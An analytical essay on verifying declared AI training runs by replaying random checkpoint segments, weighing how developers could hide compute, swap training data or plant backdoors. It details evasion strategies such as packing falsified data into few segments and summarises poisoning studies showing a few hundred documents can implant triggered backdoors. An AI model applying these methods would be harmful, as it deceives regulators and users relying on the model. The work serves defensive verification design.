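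A much stricter limit may be possible. When Choi and colleagues added 1/32 more data to one segment in the middle of the 70-million-parameter Pythia run, they saw a spike in the weight changes. However, they leave the choice of threshold to later work, and they don't settle whether misreported training settings could hide a large weight change without spoiling the training.

If a developer adds the same proportion of extra training to every segment, all the weight changes rise together and no spike appears. But any segment picked at random for checking will then contain extra training.

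If compute accounting lets the verifier explain nearly all the chip-hours, a developer that understates one run must overstate another to cover the extra training. Suppose the developer declares 2 × 10^27 operations across all its runs and secretly doubles one of 5 × 10^26. Even if false segments take no compute to make, it must invent another 5 × 10^26 operations of declared work, which is 25% of its declared total. This share doesn't depend on how tightly it packs the extra training into the understated run.

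Accounting is useful only if it is precise. If 5% of that fleet's work goes unexplained, a cheater could hide 10^26 operations, enough to reach the California threshold without falsifying any segment. Some imprecision is hard to avoid. Baker and colleagues note that chips may run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have set it up.

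The verifier must assume an efficiency to convert declared operations into chip-hours. If it assumes 40% when the developer has reached 50%, the declared training needs only four-fifths of the chip-hours the verifier allows for it, which leaves a fifth free for other uses. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best efficiency achievable in practice and helping less skilled developers reach it, since otherwise honest developers who fell short would be unable to explain all their chip-hours.

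### Lies that leave every segment true

Some false accounts of compute contain no false segments. One is the hidden head start, in which a developer passes off an already trained model as untrained. The earlier training could be any size, so r can be as large as the developer likes while f stays at zero.

Shavit describes a variant in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones, each claimed to start where the last one ended. A run of 4 × 10^25 operations could appear as five runs of 8 × 10^24, each below the European threshold of 10^25. Shavit proposes requiring developers to generate the starting weights from a prescribed random seed, which rules out both lies. The verifier can check the starting weights with almost no computation by generating them itself.

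Checking only whether the starting weights look random is not enough. Choi and colleagues report that an attacker can pass such tests with weights chosen to suit the attack. Their own dataset-based seed includes a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, which lets it repeat an experiment with different starting weights. This leaves about four billion possible seeds for each dataset, and a cheater might hope that one of them leads, after honest training on the declared data, to the model it already has.

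Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for ordinary neural networks. Neurons within a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, if their connections move with them. A layer of 1,000 neurons has more than 10^2,500 possible orderings. Random starting weights are equally likely to lead to any of these equivalent versions, so the chance of landing near a particular one is tiny. The argument depends on the versions lying far apart, which Choi and colleagues have not proved. It fails for linear models, where all starting weights lead to about the same final weights, and for datasets so trivial that they always produce the same weights.

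A strict rule on seeds would also prohibit much ordinary work, since fine-tuning starts from an existing model. A practical rule would have to let a run start from either a seed or the final checkpoint of another declared run, and in the second case add the compute of the two runs together. The five short runs above would then count as one run of 4 × 10^25. This rule would need a registry that covers all runs, including small ones.

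A developer can also overstate its training compute and pass replay without falsifying any segment. It might claim the same run twice, or claim credit for computations in its code that serve no purpose and that its chips never performed. Baker and colleagues propose checking for near-duplicate declarations, inspecting the code for unneeded work, and comparing the model's performance with scaling laws, the fitted curves that predict performance from training compute. They think unneeded computations would be the hardest kind of overstatement to detect. Without such checks, a developer could use either method to free chip-hours for undeclared work, and replaying randomly chosen segments would not catch it.

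### How much extra compute is worth hiding

If a rule forbids training runs of more than H operations, Shavit's scheme guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, which perform at least half of their operations beyond the limit. A fingerprint of the weights taken before the run reached H does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, and a fingerprint taken just after H is unlikely to exist.

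He argues that this may not matter much. Research on scaling laws suggests that a model's loss falls at best logarithmically as compute grows, so each doubling of compute improves the loss by no more than the previous one did. A developer who uses less than twice the permitted compute therefore gains less than one doubling's improvement. Because the gain is small and scaling laws are imprecise, a moderate excess is also hard to detect from the model's performance.

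This is a good argument about capability but a weaker one about law, because a developer just over a legal cutoff can gain by hiding a small excess. Under the European rule, as Rahman summarizes it, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations must undergo safety evaluations. A developer who trains with 1.1 × 10^25 and declares 9 × 10^24 understates the run by less than a fifth but avoids the whole obligation. California's law has the same kind of cutoff at 10^26, as did the American executive order that required developers to report large runs between October 2023 and January 2025.

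Shavit proposes halving the verifier's threshold. To be sure of catching runs of 10^25, the verifier looks for any that pass 5 × 10^24. As a result, the verifier also scrutinizes honest developers whose permitted runs fall between the two figures.

For a developer well above any cutoff, extra compute is mainly worth the time it saves. If the compute in the largest runs grows by a factor g each year, a developer with r times extra is ahead of schedule by

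**lead in days = 365 × ln(1 + r) ÷ ln(g)**

Rahman estimates that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.37 times. Together, these imply that training compute grows about 4.8 times a year, or roughly fivefold. At fivefold growth, 10% extra compute equals about 22 days of growth, and 100% extra equals about 157 days.

Training methods are also improving, by about three times a year on Rahman's figures. Compute and methods together grow about 14-fold a year, so the same extra compute gains a cheater even less time. A strict international agreement would slow this growth, so the same extra compute would gain more time. To model such an agreement, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6% in chip performance per dollar, 50% in methods and 3% in spending, or about 1.6-fold combined.

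| Extra compute | Lead at 5× growth in compute | Lead when methods improve as well (14×) | Lead under a strict agreement (1.6×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 days | 13 days | 71 days |
| 50% | 92 days | 56 days | 300 days |
| 100% | 157 days | 95 days | 513 days |

At today's pace, few developers would risk being caught for a lead of two or three weeks, so the minimum worth hiding is probably closer to half of the declared run than to a tenth. With m held to 3, hiding half requires falsifying at least 17% of the segments, and ten draws would miss them all at most 16% of the time. Under a strict agreement, hiding a tenth gives a lead of more than two months and requires falsifying only 3% of the segments, which ten draws would miss up to 71% of the time. An agreement that slows AI development needs more sensitive checks because each hidden operation gives a longer lead.

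These figures assume that extra compute goes to more of the same training. They do not cover hidden post-training, where a small amount of compute may change a model a great deal. Lead time also does not measure the value of overstating a run, which gives the developer a second model that the rules may forbid altogether.

### Undeclared chips

A developer could also keep its transcripts accurate and train the secret model on chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Replaying the transcripts would not reveal that model. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checks on declared chips from the search for undeclared ones. They point out that a rational cheater will choose whichever route is least likely to expose it. If replay would catch a false transcript 95% of the time and inspectors would find a secret data center 40% of the time, the whole system would catch a rational cheater about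 40% of the time, and more replays would not raise that figure.

A cheater who falsifies a log needs no new hardware, but the hidden compute comes out of the declared run, so model A gets less training. Using undeclared chips avoids that loss, but somebody has to buy, house, power and operate them. By Shavit's figures, a run of 10^25 operations would keep about 320 H100 chips busy for a year at their full theoretical speed. At the 50% efficiency that Baker and colleagues consider common in training, it would take about 630 chips for a year, or 2,500 for three months. That is near the bottom of the range their proposals aim to detect, which is thousands of chips running for several months.

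For a hidden run of this size, falsifying 2% of a declared transcript may well be easier than assembling a secret cluster, and ten random draws would do little to deter it. For a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the false fraction rises to 20%, and ten draws would usually catch it. A developer planning the larger run therefore has more reason to seek undeclared chips, even though it would need ten times as many as for the smaller run.

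Shavit's main safeguard against undeclared chips is a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factories. In 2023 he counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make sufficiently advanced chips, few enough for an international body to monitor. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Rahman's modeling suggests that training spread over small sites could exceed every current legal threshold, so he recommends chip tracking and whistleblower programs. A directory would miss chips sold before it existed, but those should matter less as newer chips replace them.

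One disadvantage of falsifying a log, compared with hiding a cluster, is that the developer commits to the transcript before it knows what tests the verifier will use. Shavit suggests that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. If the rules also require developers to keep their checkpoints, a verifier can recheck an old transcript when better tests become available, and could then find a false segment that it missed in ten draws this year. Storing every checkpoint would be expensive, however.

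A developer might also split the hidden work between undeclared chips and computation concealed behind false segments, so that neither part is large enough to notice. Baker and colleagues' remedy resembles Shavit's, which is to set the limit for each check at half the amount the agreement is meant to prevent. To rule out a secret run of 10^25 within a declared run of 5 × 10^26, a verifier would then have to look for false segments making up 1% of the transcript instead of 2%.

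## Training on a different data mix

A developer can report its compute accurately and still lie about its data. It declares a permitted dataset, then trains partly on something else, such as papers on a banned subject, copyrighted books, or web text it claimed to have filtered. Training on the substitute takes as much computation as training on the data it replaces, so counting chip-hours won't reveal the swap.

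Replay can show that a model did not train on the declared files, but it can't show whether those files are clean. A developer that declares forbidden text, hoping nobody will recognize it, has no false segments, so the verifier must also search the declared data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a search for biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their list of 6,178 technical terms flagged 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

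O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with and without the text that the search flagged. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens in 131,130 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, such a run has about 1,311 segments of 419 million tokens each.

### A small share in every batch

Suppose a share q of the training examples differs from the declaration, and each segment holds b examples. If the developer scatters the substitutes at random, each example has a chance of 1 − q of being the declared one. A segment is true only if all b of its examples are, so

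**chance that a segment stays true = (1 − q)^b**

O'Brien and colleagues' main training stage used about 410 million documents, or roughly 344,000 per 100-step segment. With so many documents in each segment, even a tiny q makes a large share of the segments false.

| Share of documents swapped | Documents swapped | False segments | Chance that ten draws miss them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 41 | 3.4% | 71% |
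| 1 in 1 million | 410 | 29% | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,100 | 97% | less than one in a trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 410,000 | practically 100% | practically zero |

Shorter segments would not help the verifier here. With ten draws, the verifier reruns 10 × b documents, and the chance that none of them is a substitute is (1 − q)^(10b). This chance depends only on the total number of documents rerun.

The table counts a segment as false if one document differs, but a verifier that allows for hardware noise may miss one differing document in 344,000. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested by replay was 5% of a 1,000-step segment. *OVIG* detected far smaller changes, but over single steps. For long segments, only exact replay clearly justifies assuming that every slightly altered segment will fail.

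A developer that skips a filter it promised to use should be easy to catch. The stricter of O'Brien and colleagues' two filters removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage. Leaving them in would put about 29,000 undeclared documents in each segment, so any single draw should expose the lie. The developer would also save little, because even O'Brien and colleagues' most demanding filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

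### What a fixed data order prevents

The developer might instead try to produce a transcript with no false segments. It would need a permitted dataset on which honest training produces the same model that it already trained on forbidden data. Researchers have shown that someone who knows a model's current weights can construct or reorder training examples so that the next update moves the weights in a chosen direction. A dataset built this way could pass replay perfectly.

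The seed that sets the starting weights and the data order is meant to prevent this. Choi and colleagues compute it from the dataset:

**seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)**

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are all the items in the dataset, and r is a number the developer picks.

To design an example for step 5,000, the cheater has to know the weights at that step. Those weights depend on the seed, which depends on every item in the dataset, including the example the cheater has yet to design. Changing that example changes the seed and therefore the data order, so training never reaches the weights the cheater planned for. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the defense would fail against an example that pushed the weights the same way from almost any starting point, though they know of no method for making one.

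The verifier can test the declared order without replaying any training. It samples the data assigned to a segment and counts how many items the model memorized more over that segment than it memorized the median item in the whole dataset. If the declared order is false, about half of the sample should exceed the median, and the chance that 65 or more out of 100 do is about 0.2%. The test can place an item in a segment but doesn't show where in the segment it came, so Choi and colleagues require at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data.

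If the entire run had to use one shuffled order, developers couldn't follow the common practice of switching to better data near the end. Choi and colleagues therefore let a developer train on a series of datasets, each with its own seed, as long as each dataset is large enough that nobody could try all its possible orders.

The hash fixes the declared data and its order, but it doesn't prevent the developer's chips from processing other data. A developer can commit to a permitted dataset in the prescribed order and then train on something else in a few chosen segments. The verifier has to find these false segments through replay or traces in the checkpoints.

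### Packing the change into a few segments

In a GPT-2 experiment, Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of the training run. Each segment covered about 490 million tokens, so the extra 5% of GitHub code came to 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the run, and the extra 50% of web text came to 246 million, or 2.8%. Replay and the weight changes revealed the additions in the first, tenth and last segments, though Choi and colleagues expect smaller additions to escape detection.

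A developer that replaces some of its declared data with other data, instead of adding data, can avoid the spike in weight changes. But the replaced data then goes unused, which the skipped-data test is meant to detect. Choi and colleagues tested additions and omissions separately, so it is uncertain how well the tests work against a swap.

The skipped-data test matters because it limits packing. Let s be the share of the whole run's data that the developer needs to replace, and let κ be the largest share it can replace in one segment without attracting a replay. Then

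**f ≥ s ÷ κ**

If a developer can replace entire segments (κ = 1), swapping 1% of the run's data falsifies 1% of the segments, and ten draws miss them all 90% of the time. If the verifier replays every segment that might be missing more than a tenth of its declared data (κ = 0.1), the same swap falsifies at least 10% of the segments, and ten draws miss them all at most 35% of the time.

At least in small models, the memorization signal this test relies on can fade near the end of training, when developers commonly introduce their best data.

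If the rules ban a whole subject, the verifier can also measure how well each declared checkpoint predicts papers on that subject, without knowing which papers the developer used. A sudden improvement over a segment whose declared data contains nothing relevant would be a good reason to replay that segment. This test is much less useful when the rules only limit the share of a permitted subject, such as math, because a model trained within the limit also improves at that subject.

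### How much data it takes to learn a subject

Developers study data proportions to improve their models, and their results give a rough idea of s. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) describes the usual approach. Training draws an example of kind i with probability hᵢ, that kind's share of the mix. Researchers train models on different mixes, then fit a curve that predicts the loss on a target subject.

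To explain the shape of these curves, *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes that skills from different kinds of data compete for room in the model, and that the loss on a skill that fits depends on how many times it appeared in training. If so, the amount of data a cheater trains on matters more than its share of the run. A library of 100,000 books with 100,000 tokens each contains 10 billion tokens, which is 1.8% of a run of 550 billion tokens but only 0.07% of a run of 15 trillion.

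These laws assume that the shares stay fixed throughout training, so they describe the scattered cheat better than the packed one. Researchers also disagree about how far results from small experiments carry over. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* reports using experiments on small models to choose good mixes for larger ones, while *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that data mixture experiments don't scale without a correction.

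Filtering experiments measure the effect of training on a banned subject more directly. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on questions about potentially dangerous biology in two formats. One showed the model all four answers, and the other had it rate each answer separately. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, all answers shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
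| Dangerous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

The model scored no better than guessing on the second test after a word list was used to remove 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Assuming the removed documents were of average length, they would fill about 112 of the 1,311 segments, or 8.5%. A cheater would probably need to remove far less, since the word list also removed a lot of harmless biology. A more selective filter in the final stage removed only 5% of that stage's documents and worked almost as well.

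O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on papers from the field for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models remained resistant throughout. Those tokens amount to 0.06% of the original training data and would fill less than one of the 100-step segments, so a single false segment may be too little to teach a model a banned science.

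But this is weak evidence about what a developer could do. The retraining made two passes over a fairly small collection of papers, at a learning rate about a fifteenth of the original training's peak. A developer could insert the data earlier, when the learning rate is higher, and choose it from a much larger collection.

Experiments with medical text suggest that even a small amount of leaked data can teach a model a lot. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed whole medical documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. When they instead removed individual medical words and phrases wherever they appeared, it did only about as well as an unfiltered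 model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The difference suggests that models learn a lot of medicine from passing mentions in documents about other things.

Rathi and Radford also added random errors to the labels that determined what the filter removed. When the filter was fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective. So a cheater might need far less than the 8.5% that O'Brien and colleagues removed. But the data that slipped past the filter in these experiments was scattered through the run, and a cheater who scattered data the same way would falsify nearly every segment. Rathi and Radford think a developer could train a filtered subject back into a model fairly efficiently, which would let a cheater use fewer segments, though they expect it to remain expensive for an outsider.

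All of this concerns knowledge, but a model can produce toxic text without precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic and harmful text only slightly protected a model against later training that brought the behavior back. We can therefore infer little from their filtering results about how much undeclared toxic text would be worth hiding.

### Better data late in the run

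Skills such as math seem to need a smaller share, at least when the data comes late. Many developers now end the main run with a phase that *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls mid-training. In this phase, developers switch to better or more specialized data, change the learning rate schedule and often introduce longer texts.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports results from this phase for a 1-billion-parameter model in an openly documented family. The model trained on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion tokens (1.2% of the total) of selected text with a lot of math. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, rose from 3.3% before the selected text to 43.8% after it.

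Some of that gain could have come from lowering the learning rate, which usually improves a model by itself. The OLMo 2 developers checked this with the 7-billion-parameter model. They started from the same checkpoint each time, trained on 50 billion tokens of different mixes, and tested the results on 200 GSM8K questions.

| Late data | Instruction or math data as a share of the whole run | Score |
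|---|---|---|
| None (before the phase) | – | 28.5% |
| Same mix as earlier in the run | – | 27.0% |
| Better web and reference text | – | 28.5% |
| Better text plus instruction data | 0.12% | 46.0% |
| Better text plus more math | 0.32% | 52.0% |

Lowering the learning rate did not improve this skill, so the improvement must come from the data. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about three points. The 17-to-24-point gains are therefore reliable, but the difference between the last two rows may be noise. The mixes also differed in other ways, including how much code they contained.

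The kind of data the developer adds matters as well as the amount. The better text in the third row was already about 5% math, but it didn't raise the score. It also included about 1.5 million tokens of GSM8K's practice problems, with no clear effect.

In a transcript of 1,000 equal segments, the whole late phase would fill about 12 segments. The math alone would fit into four and the instruction data into two, but the OLMo 2 developers blended these with other text over the full phase. Packing the math into four segments might teach the model less or make it forget other things.

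Other models improved after similarly short phases. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose GSM8K score rose from 6.7% to 23.5%. Its developers compared late phases of 40 million and 5 billion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that a 72-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1% in the last 90 of its 6,190 steps, which used 1.3% of its tokens. Its scores on some simpler tests fell slightly.

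In the OLMo 2 comparison, continuing with the old data mix while lowering the learning rate raised MMLU by 2 points, and the best new mix raised it by 3.3. A cheater who swapped the data would therefore gain only 1.3 points over keeping the old mix.

A developer can also pack the data too late and too tightly for it to help. Meta tried ending the training of its Llama 3 models on math problems, which helped the model with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 405 billion. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) attributes the failure to how small the phase was. The larger model processed 16 million tokens per step, so the phase's 40 million tokens lasted less than three steps, and by then the learning rate was almost zero.

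In the same paper, good data had the most effect on a model with 3.9 billion parameters when it came halfway through continued training. A verifier therefore can't concentrate its draws on the last few segments.

Some late phases are long. The one in *Olmo 3* (2025) used 100 billion tokens. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes models that trained on 2.28 trillion tokens before moving to a late pool of 1.26 trillion, which is more than a third of the total if the developers went through it once. The late phase in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) included more than 2 trillion tokens of code, math and instruction data. A developer that lied about an entire phase of this size would be easy to catch. But honest developers chose these amounts, and far less data might be enough to help a cheater.

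### The minimum by aim and placement

The last two columns below show the false fraction if the developer packs the substitute data as tightly as possible, first with no limit on how much of each segment is replaced and then with a limit of one tenth. The first two rows and the upper figure in the third use the 1,311-segment run as a guide, and the last row uses the OLMo 2 runs.

| Aim | Share of data replaced | Scattered through the run | Packed, no limit | Packed, at most a tenth of each segment |
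|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one copyrighted text | One document | One segment | One segment | One segment |
| Skip a promised filter | About 8.5% | 100% | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Teach a banned science | Perhaps 0.1% to 8.5% | Nearly 100% | 0.1% to 8.5% | 1% to 85% |
| Improve a skill with late data | 0.1% to 1.2% | Nearly 100% | 0.1% to 1.2% | 1% to 12% |

Random replay would almost never catch a developer that adds one copyrighted text, since replaying ten random segments out of 1,311 would find it less than 1% of the time. A single text also adds almost nothing to a large model, so the violation matters more legally than practically. A developer that wanted to train on a whole library of copyrighted texts would be in a similar position to one that wanted to teach its model a banned science.

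For a banned science, the range is too wide to be very useful. The true minimum is probably well below 8.5%, because so much of the filtered text was irrelevant, but the lower figure of 0.1% is little more than a guess based on the failed retraining. Without a limit on packing, ten draws would miss the cheat 41% of the time even at 8.5%, and 99% at 0.1%.

The range for late data is based on better measurements. Ten draws would miss a packed swap between 88% and 99% of the time, or between 27% and 90% if the skipped-data test works as hoped. That test would help more than a few extra draws, but only if it still works when the learning rate is low.

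Longer runs would lower these minimums if the amount of data needed stays about the same. The 13 billion tokens of math in the OLMo 2 comparison would be 0.09% of a run of 15 trillion tokens, or less than one segment in a thousand. The comparison covered only one model size, so larger models may need more or less data.

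## Planting a backdoor

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A developer could use one to keep secret control over a model that other people rely on, or to hide an ability from inspectors who don't know the trigger. Planting a simple backdoor takes far less undeclared data than teaching a model a scientific field.

### A few hundred documents

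The best measurements come from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

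At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes did not change this pattern.

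Earlier studies had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. To test this with another behavior, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

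The count was also nearly constant in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to make the same switch to German. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a curve to the results, with N for the total number of examples and x for the number poisoned:

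**success rate = (2 ÷ N)^(0.9^x)**

Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, raising the success rate toward 1. A larger N lowers the success rate only weakly. By this formula, raising N from 1,000 examples to 100,000 increases the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by about a sixth. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the curve is unreliable for much larger datasets.

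They suggest that larger models make up for the dilution by learning from fewer examples. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct the model's learned response to the trigger.

### Larger models and more harmful behavior

In its summary of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. It notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training than to make them produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

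In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behavior. They trained three models to work as agents that type commands into a computer, with a backdoor that made the agents download and run an outside program. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens in the main training run, and all later training was clean.

The table shows how often the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries. One trigger was a kind of file path that could appear in a user's ordinary request. The other was a rare string of characters hidden in text the agent had to read.

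| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor was stronger in larger models, so scale did not protect against it. But it needed far more poison than the gibberish attack did. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the largest model responded to the rare string on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for a single run at the full amount.

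These results don't settle whether the number of documents needed stays constant for harmful behaviors, because Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same amount of data. They suggest that 250 documents is a minimum for a simple behavior, and that a backdoor a developer would find useful may need thousands of times as many.

### One false segment

The minimum useful fraction depends on how many segments these quantities fill. In the run by O'Brien and colleagues, a 100-step segment held about 419 million tokens. The 420,000 tokens of poison would fill a thousandth of that segment, and the 100 million tokens that Hu and colleagues used would fill about a quarter. If the poison still works when packed together, either backdoor requires only one false segment.

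With one false segment among n, the chance of catching it is easy to work out exactly. The first draw misses it with probability (n − 1) ÷ n. The second draw comes from the n − 1 segments that remain, so it misses with probability (n − 2) ÷ (n − 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, almost everything cancels and leaves (n − k) ÷ n. Therefore

**chance that k draws find the one false segment = k ÷ n**

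*SciCheck* makes this calculation for its own runs, using a planted backdoor as the example. The runs had between about 80 and 660 segments, so ten draws would find a single altered segment between 1.5% and 12% of the time. The networks were small and nobody planted a backdoor in them, but the formula depends only on the number of segments.

The next table shows the formula's results for the models that Souly and colleagues trained, assuming segments of 419 million tokens. The last row is for a hypothetical run of 15 trillion tokens in which 250 documents are still enough. The two right-hand columns give the chance that ten draws include a false segment, first with the documents scattered at random and then with all of them in one segment.

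| Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Segments | Found if scattered | Found if packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29 | almost 100% | 34% |
| 40 billion | 0.001% | 95 | almost 100% | 10% |
| 140 billion | 0.0003% | 334 | almost 100% | 3% |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | 621 | 98% | 1.6% |
| 15 trillion | 0.000003% | 35,800 | 7% | 0.03% |

If a backdoor takes the same number of documents at any run size, the minimum fraction of segments that must be false approaches zero as the run grows. Even if the developer scatters the documents, 250 of them can make at most 250 segments false, which is most of a small run but only 0.7% of a run with 35,800 segments.

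The "scattered" column also assumes exact replay, since a verifier that allows for hardware noise could miss a single altered document.

Suppose instead that a harmful backdoor always needs 0.1% of the data, so the minimum fraction doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. In the 15-trillion-token run, the poison would fill about 36 segments, and ten draws would still find a packed backdoor only about 1% of the time. As long as packing works, it makes little practical difference to random replay whether a backdoor needs a fixed amount of poison or a fixed share of the data.

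### Changing ten answers

A developer may want something narrower than a triggered behavior, such as a particular wrong answer to a particular input. *OVIG* tested whether ordinary benchmarks would reveal this kind of change. In 10,000-step runs of an image classifier and a 4-billion-parameter language model, a simulated trainer chose ten predictions to alter and manipulated 100 steps for each one.

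All ten changes succeeded in both models, with too little effect on accuracy to arouse suspicion. The image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%, and the language model's accuracy at predicting the next token rose by 0.02 percentage points.

Each change used 1% of the steps. If the 100 steps for each change filled exactly one segment, checking ten of the run's 100 segments at random would catch a single change 10% of the time and at least one of ten changes 67% of the time. A cheater who makes many changes therefore runs a much greater risk of being caught than one who makes a single change.

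This is weaker evidence about backdoors than the perfect success rate suggests, because altering the answer to one known input is easier than teaching a behavior that must appear whenever the trigger does, whatever the rest of the input contains. The manipulations in this test also didn't have to pass replay. In a separate test on the language model, the same kind of attack altered 86% of its targets when nothing limited it and none when the trainer had to stay within *OVIG*'s tolerance. The limit reduced the average push toward the wrong answer by a factor of more than 100,000. So a cheater would escape a verifier with a precise check only if the verifier drew none of the manipulated segments.

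### Whether one segment is enough

The estimate of one false segment depends on the cheater fitting all the poison into that segment. If the cheater had to spread the poison out or repeat it, the minimum number of false segments would rise.

Souly and colleagues found that the Pythia model needed more poisoned examples in total when they packed more into each batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples, and that adding more examples to a single update helps less. Still, about four fully poisoned batches made the language switch work well at each of three points in training. Those four batches held about 4,100 examples, but four steps fit easily into a 100-step segment.

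Forgetting is a more serious obstacle. Souly and colleagues trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five poisoned batches (0.0035% of the run's 143,000 steps) and then on clean data for about 1,000 steps. The backdoor weakened quickly at first, then more slowly, and still partly worked at the end. In other tests with at least 1,700 clean steps, backdoors that all started near 100% success faded at different rates, depending on how the poison had been mixed into the data. Because they compared only three mixes, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which kind lasts longest. They did not give the gibberish backdoor a separate period of clean training.

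The timing of the poison mattered more in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When the poison came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. When it came last, 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor if the learning rate stayed constant. If the learning rate fell steadily, as it often does in practice, late poison had little effect. Spreading the poison evenly worked best under both learning rate schedules.

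That is the best evidence that a cheater might have to falsify more than one segment. If the cheater had to repeat the poison in ten of the run's 621 segments, ten random draws would find at least one of them about 15% of the time, up from 1.6% with a single poisoned segment, so most cheaters would still get through.

Training directly against a backdoor removes it more effectively than ordinary clean training. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned models on German questions with English answers, the opposite of what the backdoor had taught. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated it in the Pythia model. However, they knew what the hidden behavior was when they designed this training, and a verifier usually wouldn't.

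Clean training without that knowledge barely weakened the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. With the ordinary file path as the trigger, the largest model issued the harmful command on 92.0% of prompts after learning to follow instructions, 91.3% after training on human preferences, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. They did not test a mid-training phase, which a typical modern run includes and which might weaken the backdoor more.

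*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend with size. Its poison made models prefer one of two named things over the other. About 40% of the effect survived fine-tuning in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% survived in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. This may be because the poison changed the model's answers to ordinary questions, which fine-tuning also affects. A behavior that appears only with a trigger may survive fine-tuning because the trigger isn't in the fine-tuning data. The models were also smaller than most of those Hu and colleagues used.

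Earlier results are also mixed. Souly and colleagues cite one study in which a gibberish backdoor survived later training but most backdoors for evading safety rules did not. In another, backdoors survived better in larger models, but the researchers had added them after the main training run.

Most of this research assumes an attacker who slips documents into public data and cannot control when the model sees them. A dishonest developer can choose when the model sees the poison, test the backdoor after each stage of training, and add more poison if the effect has faded. Forgetting therefore probably adds at most a few segments to the number the developer must falsify.

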